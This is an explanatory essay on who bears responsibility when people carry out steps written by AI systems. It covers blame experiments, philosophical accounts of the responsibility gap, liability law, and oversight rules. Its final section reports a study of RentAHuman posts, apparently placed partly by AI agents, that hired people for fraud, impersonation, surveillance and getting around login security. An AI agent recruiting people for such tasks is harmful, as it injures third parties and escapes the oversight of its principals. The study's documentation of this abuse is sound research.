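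The third row comes closest to a person carrying out a machine's steps. The man who followed the order received 87 points, while the AI that followed the same order in the first row received 47. Participants excused the AI far more than the man for following orders, presumably because they thought he was freer to refuse. Carro and Lagnado suggest a similar explanation. However, the man knew he was robbing a bank, and nobody in these experiments carried out a harmful step in good faith. His score is therefore weak evidence of how people would judge an engineer who believes a fix is safe.

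Another experiment added the AI's developer, who had either ignored worrying test results or failed to test the system properly. Participants gave the developer a large share of the responsibility. Their ratings of the user fell, especially when the user had only asked for money, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. The blame an executor receives may therefore depend on who else appears in the account of the accident. A company that publishes a short report about an employee's mistake and leaves out the testing is likely to make the employee look worse, even if everything in it is true.

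### Mock juries and radiologists

Doctors have particular reason to care about these judgements because a jury may decide whether they were negligent. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed in a stroke patient or a chest abnormality. One version of the case didn't mention AI. In the other four, an AI system had also examined the scan, and the researchers varied what it had found and what they told jurors about its errors.

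AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, gives the percentages of jurors who held the radiologist liable:

| Missed finding | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both columns. Jurors may reasonably have thought that a correct warning gave the radiologist an extra reason to look again. Even so, a radiologist who fears a lawsuit will notice that a mistake is legally safer when the AI makes it too. But agreeing with the AI gave only partial protection, since at least half of the jurors still found the radiologist liable.

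When jurors learned that half of the system's alerts were wrong, the share who found the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. This is useful context, because radiologists must dismiss many alerts. But half of the alerts were also right, and a one-in-two chance of a brain bleed is an excellent reason to look again, so the false alarm rate is a poor excuse for not doing so.

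The same team then asked whether the way a radiologist works affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment with 282 people. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found the radiologist at fault for looking at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist looked twice. Participants seem to have judged the effort as well as the result. That is fairer than judging the result alone, although a second look can be a mere formality. Bernstein told Penn State that people's views of AI and human liability are changing quickly, so these percentages may become outdated.

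### Two nurses and the responsibility gap

Who deserves blame depends on what the person could have known and done, so none of these experiments can establish it. Suppose two nurses, Ana and Ben, each give a child twice the right dose of a drug because the hospital's software recommended it.

In Ana's case, a faulty update has changed the figure for a new drug in both the software and the guide that nurses use to check it. She compares the two and they agree, and nothing else on the ward could have revealed the error.

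In Ben's case, a clerk has entered the child's weight as 20 kg instead of 10 kg. The correct weight is on the chart by the bed, and Ben is supposed to compare the two. He has time to check the chart but doesn't.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that some harms caused by machines are nobody's responsibility. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither may be able to predict its behaviour. Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold people responsible for something they could not control, so society would have to give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

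On this view, Ana is not to blame. But her case has no responsibility gap if an engineer at the software company should have tested the update. There would be a gap if a language model had invented the dose and neither its maker nor the hospital could have predicted the error. Ben's case has no gap in either version, because he could have kept the overdose from reaching the child.

This is also why a gap can endanger executors. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher warned that people who want to punish someone for a harm may pick an innocent person if they can't find a guilty one. Ana gave the injection and her name is in the record, so she is an obvious candidate.

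Other philosophers deny that the gap exists. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argues that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has enough control to be responsible for what it does, because the commander decides whether to use it. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new machines. We can ask someone to explain a harm, or to put it right, without first proving that they deserve punishment.

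Ana therefore owes the family an honest account of what she did, and the managers who chose the software owe an account of how they tested it. Ben owes an account too, but his will include admitting that he skipped a check.

The deniers have the better argument about most errors of language models. Nobody may be able to predict which step will be wrong, but a deployer can learn by testing that, say, two steps in a hundred will be. Using the model at that error rate is then an ordinary decision, and the people who make it can be asked to justify it. Matthias's worry still applies in a narrower set of cases. If the maker and the hospital tested carefully, the software prevented more overdoses than it caused, and Ana did her job, then a child has been harmed although no one did anything wrong. Deniers can call that an accident, as they would if a well-maintained lift failed. The child's family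 may still have a claim to compensation, even if no one is to blame.

### Control and organisations

A third group of philosophers asks what it would take for people to stay responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant facts of the situation and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for its effects.

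Both overdoses fail the first condition, since the software did not respond to the child's real needs. Under the second, Ana's overdose does not trace back to her, because nothing she knew about the system would have let her find the fault. It may trace back to the engineer who released the update. Ben's overdose traces back to him, since he knew how to find the error and knew that finding it was his job. If the hospital had given him so many patients that he could not read the charts, he would still have known what to do but would have lacked control. The account is more useful for designing a job than for dividing blame afterwards, because it can show that nobody had meaningful control without settling who should have made sure somebody had it.

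In 2025, Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein argued that language models in organisations worsen the old problem of "many hands", where it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an outcome because many people contributed to it. They said that before allocating responsibility, we should look at many agents, at several levels, and at how they interact.

In Ana's case, this means looking at whoever let one update change both the software and the guide, which made her check worthless. In Ben's, it means also looking at the clerk, the designers of a form that accepted an unlikely weight, and the managers who may have tolerated skipped checks for years. None of this clears Ben. If ten people could each have prevented the overdose by doing their duty, all ten can be at fault, and Ben is no less at fault because others are too.

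Investigators who look widely for responsibility can conclude that everyone was responsible, which commits no one to doing anything. They can avoid this by saying what each person should have done differently. For example, "the pharmacy should have kept a guide that the software company could not change" is specific enough for the pharmacy to answer, unlike "the hospital shares responsibility."

None of the four approaches supports blaming Ana, and all can support blaming Ben to some degree. They differ mainly about who else is responsible and whether anyone must be. Most of the ethical argument depends on the distinction between the two nurses, but the experiments above hardly test it.

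### Measuring the person's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to put a number on how much a person contributes when working with a machine. In Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, the measure is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's output is known. If *Y* is the machine's output and *Z* is the action that follows, the score in the simplest case is

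Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

*H*(*Z*) is the *entropy* of the action, which measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about it. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty left when the observer knows what the machine recommended. For a choice between two actions with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit if the actions are equally likely and 0 if one of them is certain.

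Suppose software tells a nurse to give a drug half the time and withhold it the other half. If the nurse always obeys, anyone who has seen the screen knows what the nurse will do. The remaining uncertainty is 0, so the score is 0 ÷ 1 = 0.

If the nurse follows 90% of the instructions of each kind, he or she still gives the drug half the time, so *H*(*Z*) is 1. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

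A nurse who departs from one instruction in ten scores about 0.47, and a nurse who ignores the screen completely scores 1. The score is therefore not the percentage of decisions that the nurse made.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon that identifies targets but leaves the decision to fire to an operator. They assumed that the operator knew how accurate the machine was and made the best use of its advice. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's score fell below 20%. When the machine was three times as good, the score was close to 0. An employer can therefore give someone the final decision and still leave them with almost no influence on what happens. The researchers warn that claiming such a person is responsible may expose that person to unjustified legal liability and self-blame.

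In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer (2019), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, found that the model's predicted responsibility scores correlated strongly with people's actual scores and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were bad at the task and had a much better machine. They relied on the machine too little, and their extra contribution made the result worse.

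### Why a high score can mean carelessness

The measure counts every departure from the machine's advice as a human contribution, whether or not the person had a reason for it. A nurse who carefully overrides one instruction in ten scores 0.47, and so does a tired nurse who presses the wrong button one time in ten. The score is defensible as a description of causes because both nurses influenced the outcome, but only the first exercised judgement.

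Someone who does the reverse of every instruction scores 0, just like someone who obeys every one, because the action can still be predicted perfectly from the screen. More seriously, a nurse who checks every instruction and finds them all correct scores 0, and so does Ben if he never checks anything. A lawyer could not use a score of 0 to defend Ben, because the family's complaint is that he failed to contribute.

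Comparing people's actual scores with the model's prediction helps a little in judging who deserves blame. If a competent nurse with the same information would score 0.3 and Ben scores 0, he is probably relying on the software too much. If a competent nurse would also score close to 0, as in Ana's situation, the hospital designed a job in which a nurse could make no difference.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) added two measures for single events, where there is no long record from which to calculate entropy. One measures how much the person's own information, rather than the machine's, shaped what a rational person would have believed. The other measures how reasonable the person's action was by comparing its expected value with that of the best available action.

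In their example, an alarm reports a signal, which could be a fault in a machine. Going by the alarm alone, the chance of a real signal is 72%. The person's own observation puts it at only 1%, and combining the two gives 8%. A correct decision is worth 10 points, a false alarm costs 10 and a missed signal costs 20:

- Acting on the alarm is worth 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4.
- Ignoring it is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6.

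The person ignores the alarm, and the signal turns out to be real. The person's own information accounts for 79% of the first measure, yet the decision scores 1, the maximum, for reasonableness. So someone can reject a correct warning, cause a loss and still have made the right decision with the information they had, a possibility that many of the mock jurors may have missed.

The new measure partly answers the objection about carelessness, since pressing the wrong button would usually score close to 0. But calculating it requires probabilities and values that investigators seldom have, and the score depends on the choice of units. An action worth 0.25 points less than the best one scores 78%. If the analyst records the same values in units a tenth of the size, the gap becomes 2.5 and the score drops to 8%.

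It also excuses Ben, because it judges an action by what the person knew at the time. Ben knew only what was on the screen, and based on that, it was reasonable to give the dose. To find his mistake, an investigator has to treat his decision not to look at the chart as a separate action and ask whether that was reasonable.

A rival approach compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, call an action blameworthy to the extent that it makes the harm more likely than an alternative would have:

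blame = max(0, P(harm | action) − P(harm | alternative))

The formula has the advantage of applying to a deployer as easily as to an executor. Based on the icing experiment, an aid that is right 75% of the time would raise the stall rate from 30% to about 36%, so an airline that installed it would score 0.06. An aid that is right 90% of the time would lower the stall rate, so the airline would score 0.

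Two parts of the scheme are harder to accept. First, Qi and colleagues reduce the blame if the action saved money or effort, so an airline could partly excuse extra stalls by pointing to its savings. Second, when a system decides most cases alone and passes the doubtful ones to a person, their rule for individual cases makes the person responsible for getting a doubtful case wrong, even though he or she would have made the same mistake without the machine. If the software had passed Ana's case to her as doubtful, she would be responsible under this rule for an error that no nurse could have found.

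## What the law asks of the worker, the employer and the maker

Civil courts decide who has to pay for an injury, and they sometimes order payment from someone who did nothing blameworthy. The claims against the worker, the employer and the maker are easier to follow in an invented case.

A hospital buys software that uses a language model to read each patient's chart and write the steps for a nurse's shift. Daniel has a hip operation in the morning. His surgeon leaves a note telling staff to withhold his blood thinner for two days, but the software's list includes the usual dose at 8 p.m. The nurse, Maria, gives it without opening the note. Daniel bleeds heavily, needs a second operation and misses three months of work. His treatment and lost pay come to $60,000, and a court values his pain at another $40,000. Hospital policy requires nurses to compare every drug step with the surgeon's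 note. Finding the note takes about two minutes, and Maria had eight patients that evening.

### The claim against the nurse

Daniel has to prove *negligence*, meaning that Maria owed him a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused his injury. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) summarises the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. Courts usually judge professionals by what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. In England, a nurse can defend herself by showing that a responsible body of nurses would have acted the same way, as long as their practice has a logical basis.

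Maria's lawyer might therefore call colleagues to testify that everyone on the ward trusts the software. That would help, but might not be enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges that sank in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast, even though few other owners supplied them. American courts defer more to custom in medicine, but a custom of skipping a check that the hospital's own policy requires is a weak defence.

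Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose two minutes of a nurse's time cost $2, the software gets one drug step in 1,000 wrong, and each wrong step that reaches a patient does $100,000 of harm. If opening the note would expose 70% of wrong steps, the check prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.7 × $100,000 = $70. It is worth 35 times what it costs, and would remain worthwhile until the software got fewer than one step in 35,000 wrong.

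But Maria has to take the two extra minutes from another patient, so $2 may understate the cost of the check. If that patient is in danger, the cost may exceed $70. A court should then ask the hospital why she had so little time.

Courts have long dealt with nurses who carried out a faulty order from a person. In *Norton v. Argonaut Insurance*, a Louisiana case from 1962, a doctor raised a baby's dose of a heart drug without writing that he meant the oral form. A nurse who knew only the injectable form injected it, and the baby died. She had asked other doctors on the ward about the order but had not called the one who wrote it. The court found both her and the prescribing doctor negligent. By the same reasoning, Maria should have checked the doubtful step against the surgeon's note, because the step depended on the surgeon's order. Her position is a little better because the nurse in *Norton*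 had noticed something odd, but Maria's employer had told her to check.

Even if Maria loses a lawsuit, she probably won't pay the damages herself. Patients usually sue the hospital, which has more money and insurance, and California requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. A licensing board can still discipline her, and her employer can't take that penalty for her.

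### The claim against the hospital

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the hospital proves that Maria was careless, it also proves Daniel's case against itself. Blaming the employee is therefore a poor defence against an injured outsider, though it may work in a press statement. If a user had sued Meta for negligence over the breach, Tracy Clayton's remark that the engineer could have done other checks would have helped the user.

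Vicarious liability requires a careless employee, so the hospital would not be vicariously liable for a nurse like Ana in the previous section, who did everything anyone could expect of her. The patient would have to show that the hospital itself was negligent. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court listed four duties a hospital owes directly to its patients. A hospital must keep its equipment safe and adequate, choose competent doctors, oversee the people who practise medicine there, and adopt and enforce adequate rules.

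Daniel can use several of these duties. He can ask whether the hospital tested the software on its own patients' charts before relying on it, whether anyone reviewed earlier errors, and whether the ward had enough staff to follow the checking policy. If each of Maria's eight patients has six drug steps in a shift, checking them at two minutes each takes 8 × 6 × 2 = 96 minutes. A hospital that has not staffed the ward for that time has adopted a rule it cannot enforce, and a court could well find that negligent. The shortage of time would also make Maria's failure more excusable.

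The hospital may also have taken reasonable care and still have missed a wrong step. Writing about AI agents in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the American lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to others. If everyone took reasonable care, Daniel's negligence claim fails, and he has to look to the law on defective products.

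### Product liability in Europe

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), Daniel would have to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the software company was careless. The directive's definition of a product explicitly includes software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) cites a recital that counts AI developers as manufacturers.

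EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products. Its definition of a product does not mention software, so some patients will have to argue about whether an older program is a product.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after its release. They will have to decide whether a single wrong step makes the software defective. A patient can reasonably expect software that reads the chart not to contradict a plain instruction in it. The company can reply that no such system is perfect and that this one prevents more errors than it causes, but the directive contains no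 rule that excuses a defect because the product helps on average.

Daniel could hardly explain why a language model misread one note. The directive makes this easier for him in three ways:

- If he shows that his claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
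- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Daniel only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law has removed that defence. It would struggle to prove this about a language model, since mistakes of this kind are well known in the industry.

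Sometimes the hospital is also the maker. A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and so does one that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it into service. A hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own records could therefore take on the maker's liability without realising it.

The directive lets only individuals claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. A company whose site went down after an engineer followed bad advice, as Amazon's did, could not use the directive to recover lost sales.

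A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing for negligence by letting courts presume that a defendant's breach of certain duties of care had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Daniel lost little by the withdrawal because, according to a recital, the directive was not meant for cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then acted on it. The stated reason was that causation is no harder to prove than usual in those cases. This seems too optimistic, because Daniel would still need to show what the company did wrong when it built or tested the model.

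### Bad advice and defective products

The software company may argue that it supplied information, and that wrong information is not a defective product. EU law gives this argument some support. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was separate from the paper it was printed on. A recital in the new directive also excludes information as such.

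American courts have reached a similar result for books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia and needed liver transplants, but the publisher was not liable. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier decisions had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. One of those decisions, *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), held a chart maker liable after a crew followed its chart of a landing approach and crashed, even though the faulty procedure had come from the government and the company had published it accurately.

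Maria's list is much closer to the chart than to the mushroom book. The software computes the steps for one patient from that patient's data, and the hospital bought the software so that nurses would act on those steps. The company's argument would be stronger for a general chatbot that answers a question about blood thinners. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its text. The case later settled, so it leaves largely open whether a chatbot's answers count as a product.

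### The argument that the nurse should have checked

The company's other main defence is that Maria could have prevented the injury by opening the note, so her failure to do so broke the causal chain between the software and the harm.

This defence fails under the European Union's directive, which does not reduce a maker's liability when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. Daniel can collect the full $100,000 from the company, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. Maria's mistake affects how the company and the hospital split the payment, though their contract may already have settled that.

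A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person is the one who followed the wrong step. For example, if the software had written Daniel's instructions for taking his pills at home, and he had followed them despite a clear warning from his surgeon, he might receive less than he would for an injury caused by Maria's mistake.

American courts ask whether the intervening act was foreseeable. If a product is dangerous because someone may use it carelessly, that carelessness does not normally excuse the maker. The software company would have to argue that it could not have expected a busy nurse to follow the software's list without checking it, even though more than thirty years of experiments have shown people doing so. Maria would be more likely to break the chain of causation if the software had displayed the surgeon's note next to a warning of the conflict and she had knowingly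 overridden the warning. The Japanese judges who convicted two air traffic controllers reasoned similarly when they found nothing abnormal in the captain's decision to keep descending.

A foreseeable mistake can still reduce what the maker pays. In California each defendant is liable for all of the economic loss, but only for its own share of compensation for pain and similar harms. If a jury put half of the fault on the company and half on the hospital, Daniel could collect at most $80,000 from the company, made up of $60,000 for economic loss and half of the $40,000 for pain and similar harms. He would have to get the other $20,000 from the hospital.

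An on-screen warning telling nurses to verify every output should not reduce the maker's liability much. The leading American summary of product law advises courts not to accept a warning in place of a reasonably safe design. In Europe, a contract cannot limit the maker's liability to an injured person. A specific warning, such as one saying that the software often misreads handwritten notes, is more useful because it tells nurses when to check.

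### "The AI did it"

Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (AB 316, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others were at fault.

The statute deals with companies that blame an AI system as if it were a separate wrongdoer. It does little in Daniel's case, because companies can blame the nurse, Maria, instead. The software company will say that she should have checked, which the statute allows. Maria also "used" the software, so she cannot defend herself just by saying that the AI made the mistake, but she can argue that relying on it was reasonable.

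The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, made a similar point at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, by Zweifel-Keegan, quotes him as saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson also said that existing law should come first and that "audit trails tell the real story". His remarks concern companies that use AI agents, and the FTC enforces consumer protection law, which is not a route to damages for an injured patient. They also assume that a person instructs the tool, whereas an executor follows instructions from the tool.

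### What courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a judgment about a worker who injured someone by carrying out a step that an AI system wrote. The closest decisions involve customers, internet users and lawyers.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. He followed its instructions to buy a ticket and then apply for the discount within 90 days, but the airline refused the discount because its policy did not allow this. A Canadian tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

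*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court took a similar view in June 2026, holding Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejecting the defence that "users can check for themselves". *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a wider trend of courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for their chatbots' invented answers.

Courts have been less sympathetic to professionals. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, because lawyers have a duty to make sure their filings are accurate. Other courts have since penalised many lawyers for the same thing.

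Together, these decisions suggest that courts will protect a member of the public who trusts an AI answer but expect a professional to check it. That would be bad for Maria, but it might help a software company that sells only to hospitals, since its customers employ people whose job includes checking. This is a guess from a small number of cases, none of which involved a physical injury or a worker who had no time to check.

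More relevant judgments may come from cases like the one in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, in which a man claims that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Because he acted on the advice himself, his share of the fault is likely to be an issue. Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, while experts doubt that American law covers agents that go rogue. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the liability question "wide open". It is less open when a person carries out the harmful step, because ordinary negligence law can deal with a person, but there is a risk that only that person will be held liable.

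### Software that a professional can review

American law also uses the possibility of a human check to decide which clinical software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Since 2016, software has fallen outside the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
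- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA relaxed its reading of this test in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software counted as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgent decisions remain a problem because the professional may not have time to review anything.

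The hospital's software would probably fail the last condition if it showed Maria only a list of steps. It would be more likely to meet it if it showed each step next to the chart passage it came from, which would also have let her see the conflict in seconds.

The condition, though, depends on what the software is intended to let professionals do, not on whether they do it. A maker can meet it without measuring how often professionals review the basis for the software's recommendations or how many errors they find. Reviewing the sources did not always help the dermatologists who used CORA. With a language model, it is unclear what the "basis" is, because the model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at the answer. The FDA would have a better test if it asked makers for evidence that typical users catch typical errors.

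A maker that avoids FDA review can be easier to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims against makers of devices that had passed the agency's most demanding review. Makers of software that is not a device do not have this protection.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act directly regulates human checks on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in certain regulated products, among them many medical devices, and AI for listed uses such as hiring. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the duties of the provider, the Act's word for the maker. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

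The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears to present a risk. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must tell affected workers before it uses such a system at work.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Daniel's hospital would fall under the later date if its software counts as a medical device that an outside body has to assess. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2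 August 2030. The Omnibus also softened the duty to make staff competent in using AI, so employers now only have to take measures to support their learning. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, equivalent requirements for factory machinery are to come through the machinery rules instead.

A breach of the AI Act could help Daniel win compensation, though the Act itself gives him no right to it. Under the product directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A maker whose design made oversight impractical might face that presumption.

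Deployers have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but an injured person has three years to sue under the product directive. Unless another law requires longer storage, the hospital could lawfully delete the record of what was on Maria's screen before Daniel sues.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that only the provider has a duty to enable awareness of automation bias, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. They expect the duty to be hard to enforce, since one wrong decision does not prove that a person was biased, and they worry that providers will just issue a notice. Such a notice would probably achieve as little as Skitka's warning to the students did. Laux and Ruschemeier propose technical standards that refer to current research and hold both parties accountable, which is sensible as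 long as someone tests whether the resulting checks catch errors.

The AI Act requires something close to an independent check in one case. Before a deployer acts on a remote biometric identification, such as a match from a face recognition camera, at least two competent people must separately verify it. This rule does not apply to the police or border control where the requirement is deemed disproportionate under a law.

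### Whether oversight rules protect people or employers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government technology, examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

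In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what the human is for. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, treating someone with dignity and taking the liability. A job designed for one role may be useless for another. For example, a person needs time and information to correct errors, and a job designed only to assign liability may provide neither.

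Maria's job fits this criticism well. The hospital's policy requires her to catch the software's errors, which her workload prevents her from doing, and after the injury that policy is the best evidence against her.

The criticism applies less directly to the AI Act, because Articles 14 and 26 put duties on the provider and the deployer but none on the individual overseer. A hospital that gave Maria no time would arguably have failed to give her the "necessary support", so her lawyer could use Article 26 in her defence. The shift that Green fears is more likely to happen in disciplinary hearings and negligence suits, where an employer can present Maria as the person who was supposed to catch the error.

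Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a named human keeps someone answerable. If no one has to approve a step, an injured patient may hear only that the system produced it, and no one in particular has to find out why. A person with the authority to stop the procedure can also prevent some injuries, even if that person misses many others. These are good reasons to keep human checks, and Green does not propose simply removing people. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

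But the reply is not a reason for the named human to be the one at the bedside. Health organisations in England that introduce clinical software must appoint a clinical safety officer, an experienced clinician who assesses its risks. That officer can demand tests, delay a launch and see errors from many wards, none of which Maria can do. Someone would also be answerable if Daniel's hospital had to name the manager who accepted the software's error rate and the one who decided that a nurse with eight patients could check its output.

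## AI agents that act through hired or persuaded people

A *tasker* is a person hired, often through a platform, to do one task for an AI agent or its user. Taskers are executors too, but they lack most of what a nurse or pilot needs to catch a wrong step. When a nurse follows a wrong step, a court can ask the nurse's employer about testing and staffing, but someone who takes a $25 job from an AI agent may not know who is behind it.

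### How an agent hires someone

An AI agent can arrange for a person to carry a parcel by sending commands to a website where people offer to do such work. RentAHuman, a marketplace built for this purpose, opened on 1 February 2026. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani founded it, and according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, Liteplo built the site in a day and a half.

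Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, describe how it works. The agent connects through a software interface, a set of commands that one program can send to another. It then hires someone in four steps:

1. The agent searches people's profiles by skill, location and hourly rate, or posts a task with a description, a price and a number of places.
2. People apply, and the agent chooses among them. The platform holds the payment.
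3. The tasker does the job and sends proof, such as a photograph, a screenshot or a short report.
4. The agent marks the task as complete, and the platform releases the money.

The person hired for a task may be the only one who reads the instructions. One set of posts told people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a web address. Some of the addresses worked only on the computer running the software, so a worker who tried one would have reached their own computer instead. This mistake suggests that nobody checked the posts before they went up.

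Many more people signed up than found work. The platform reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs the company, repeats Liteplo's claim of $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue on its page *RentAHuman*. Recurring revenue usually means subscriptions, so the figure is weak evidence of completed tasks. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing in that time.

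On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 publicly visible posts. Requesters had marked 37 of them as completed, but 35 of those showed no place filled. Another 39 posts had a worker assigned, and some of those jobs may have gone ahead later.

One of the researchers applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters often get free work this way. The 35 empty posts are consistent with this, but some requesters may have closed posts they no longer needed.

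### What the posts asked for

Of the 303 posts, 99 (32.7%) came through software interfaces rather than the website. The share posted by AI agents could be higher or lower, because a person can use a software interface and an agent can operate the website through a browser. Some accounts look automated, including one that posted 20 tasks under three different names, typically 28 seconds apart.

Mehta and Deshkumar each labelled every post and then settled their disagreements. They found six kinds of abuse: creating accounts for fraud, impersonating someone at work, gathering information about places or people, faking interest on social media, getting around login security and exploiting sign-up bonuses. Their totals don't match, since the six kinds contain 35 posts but their later analysis counts 51 as abusive.

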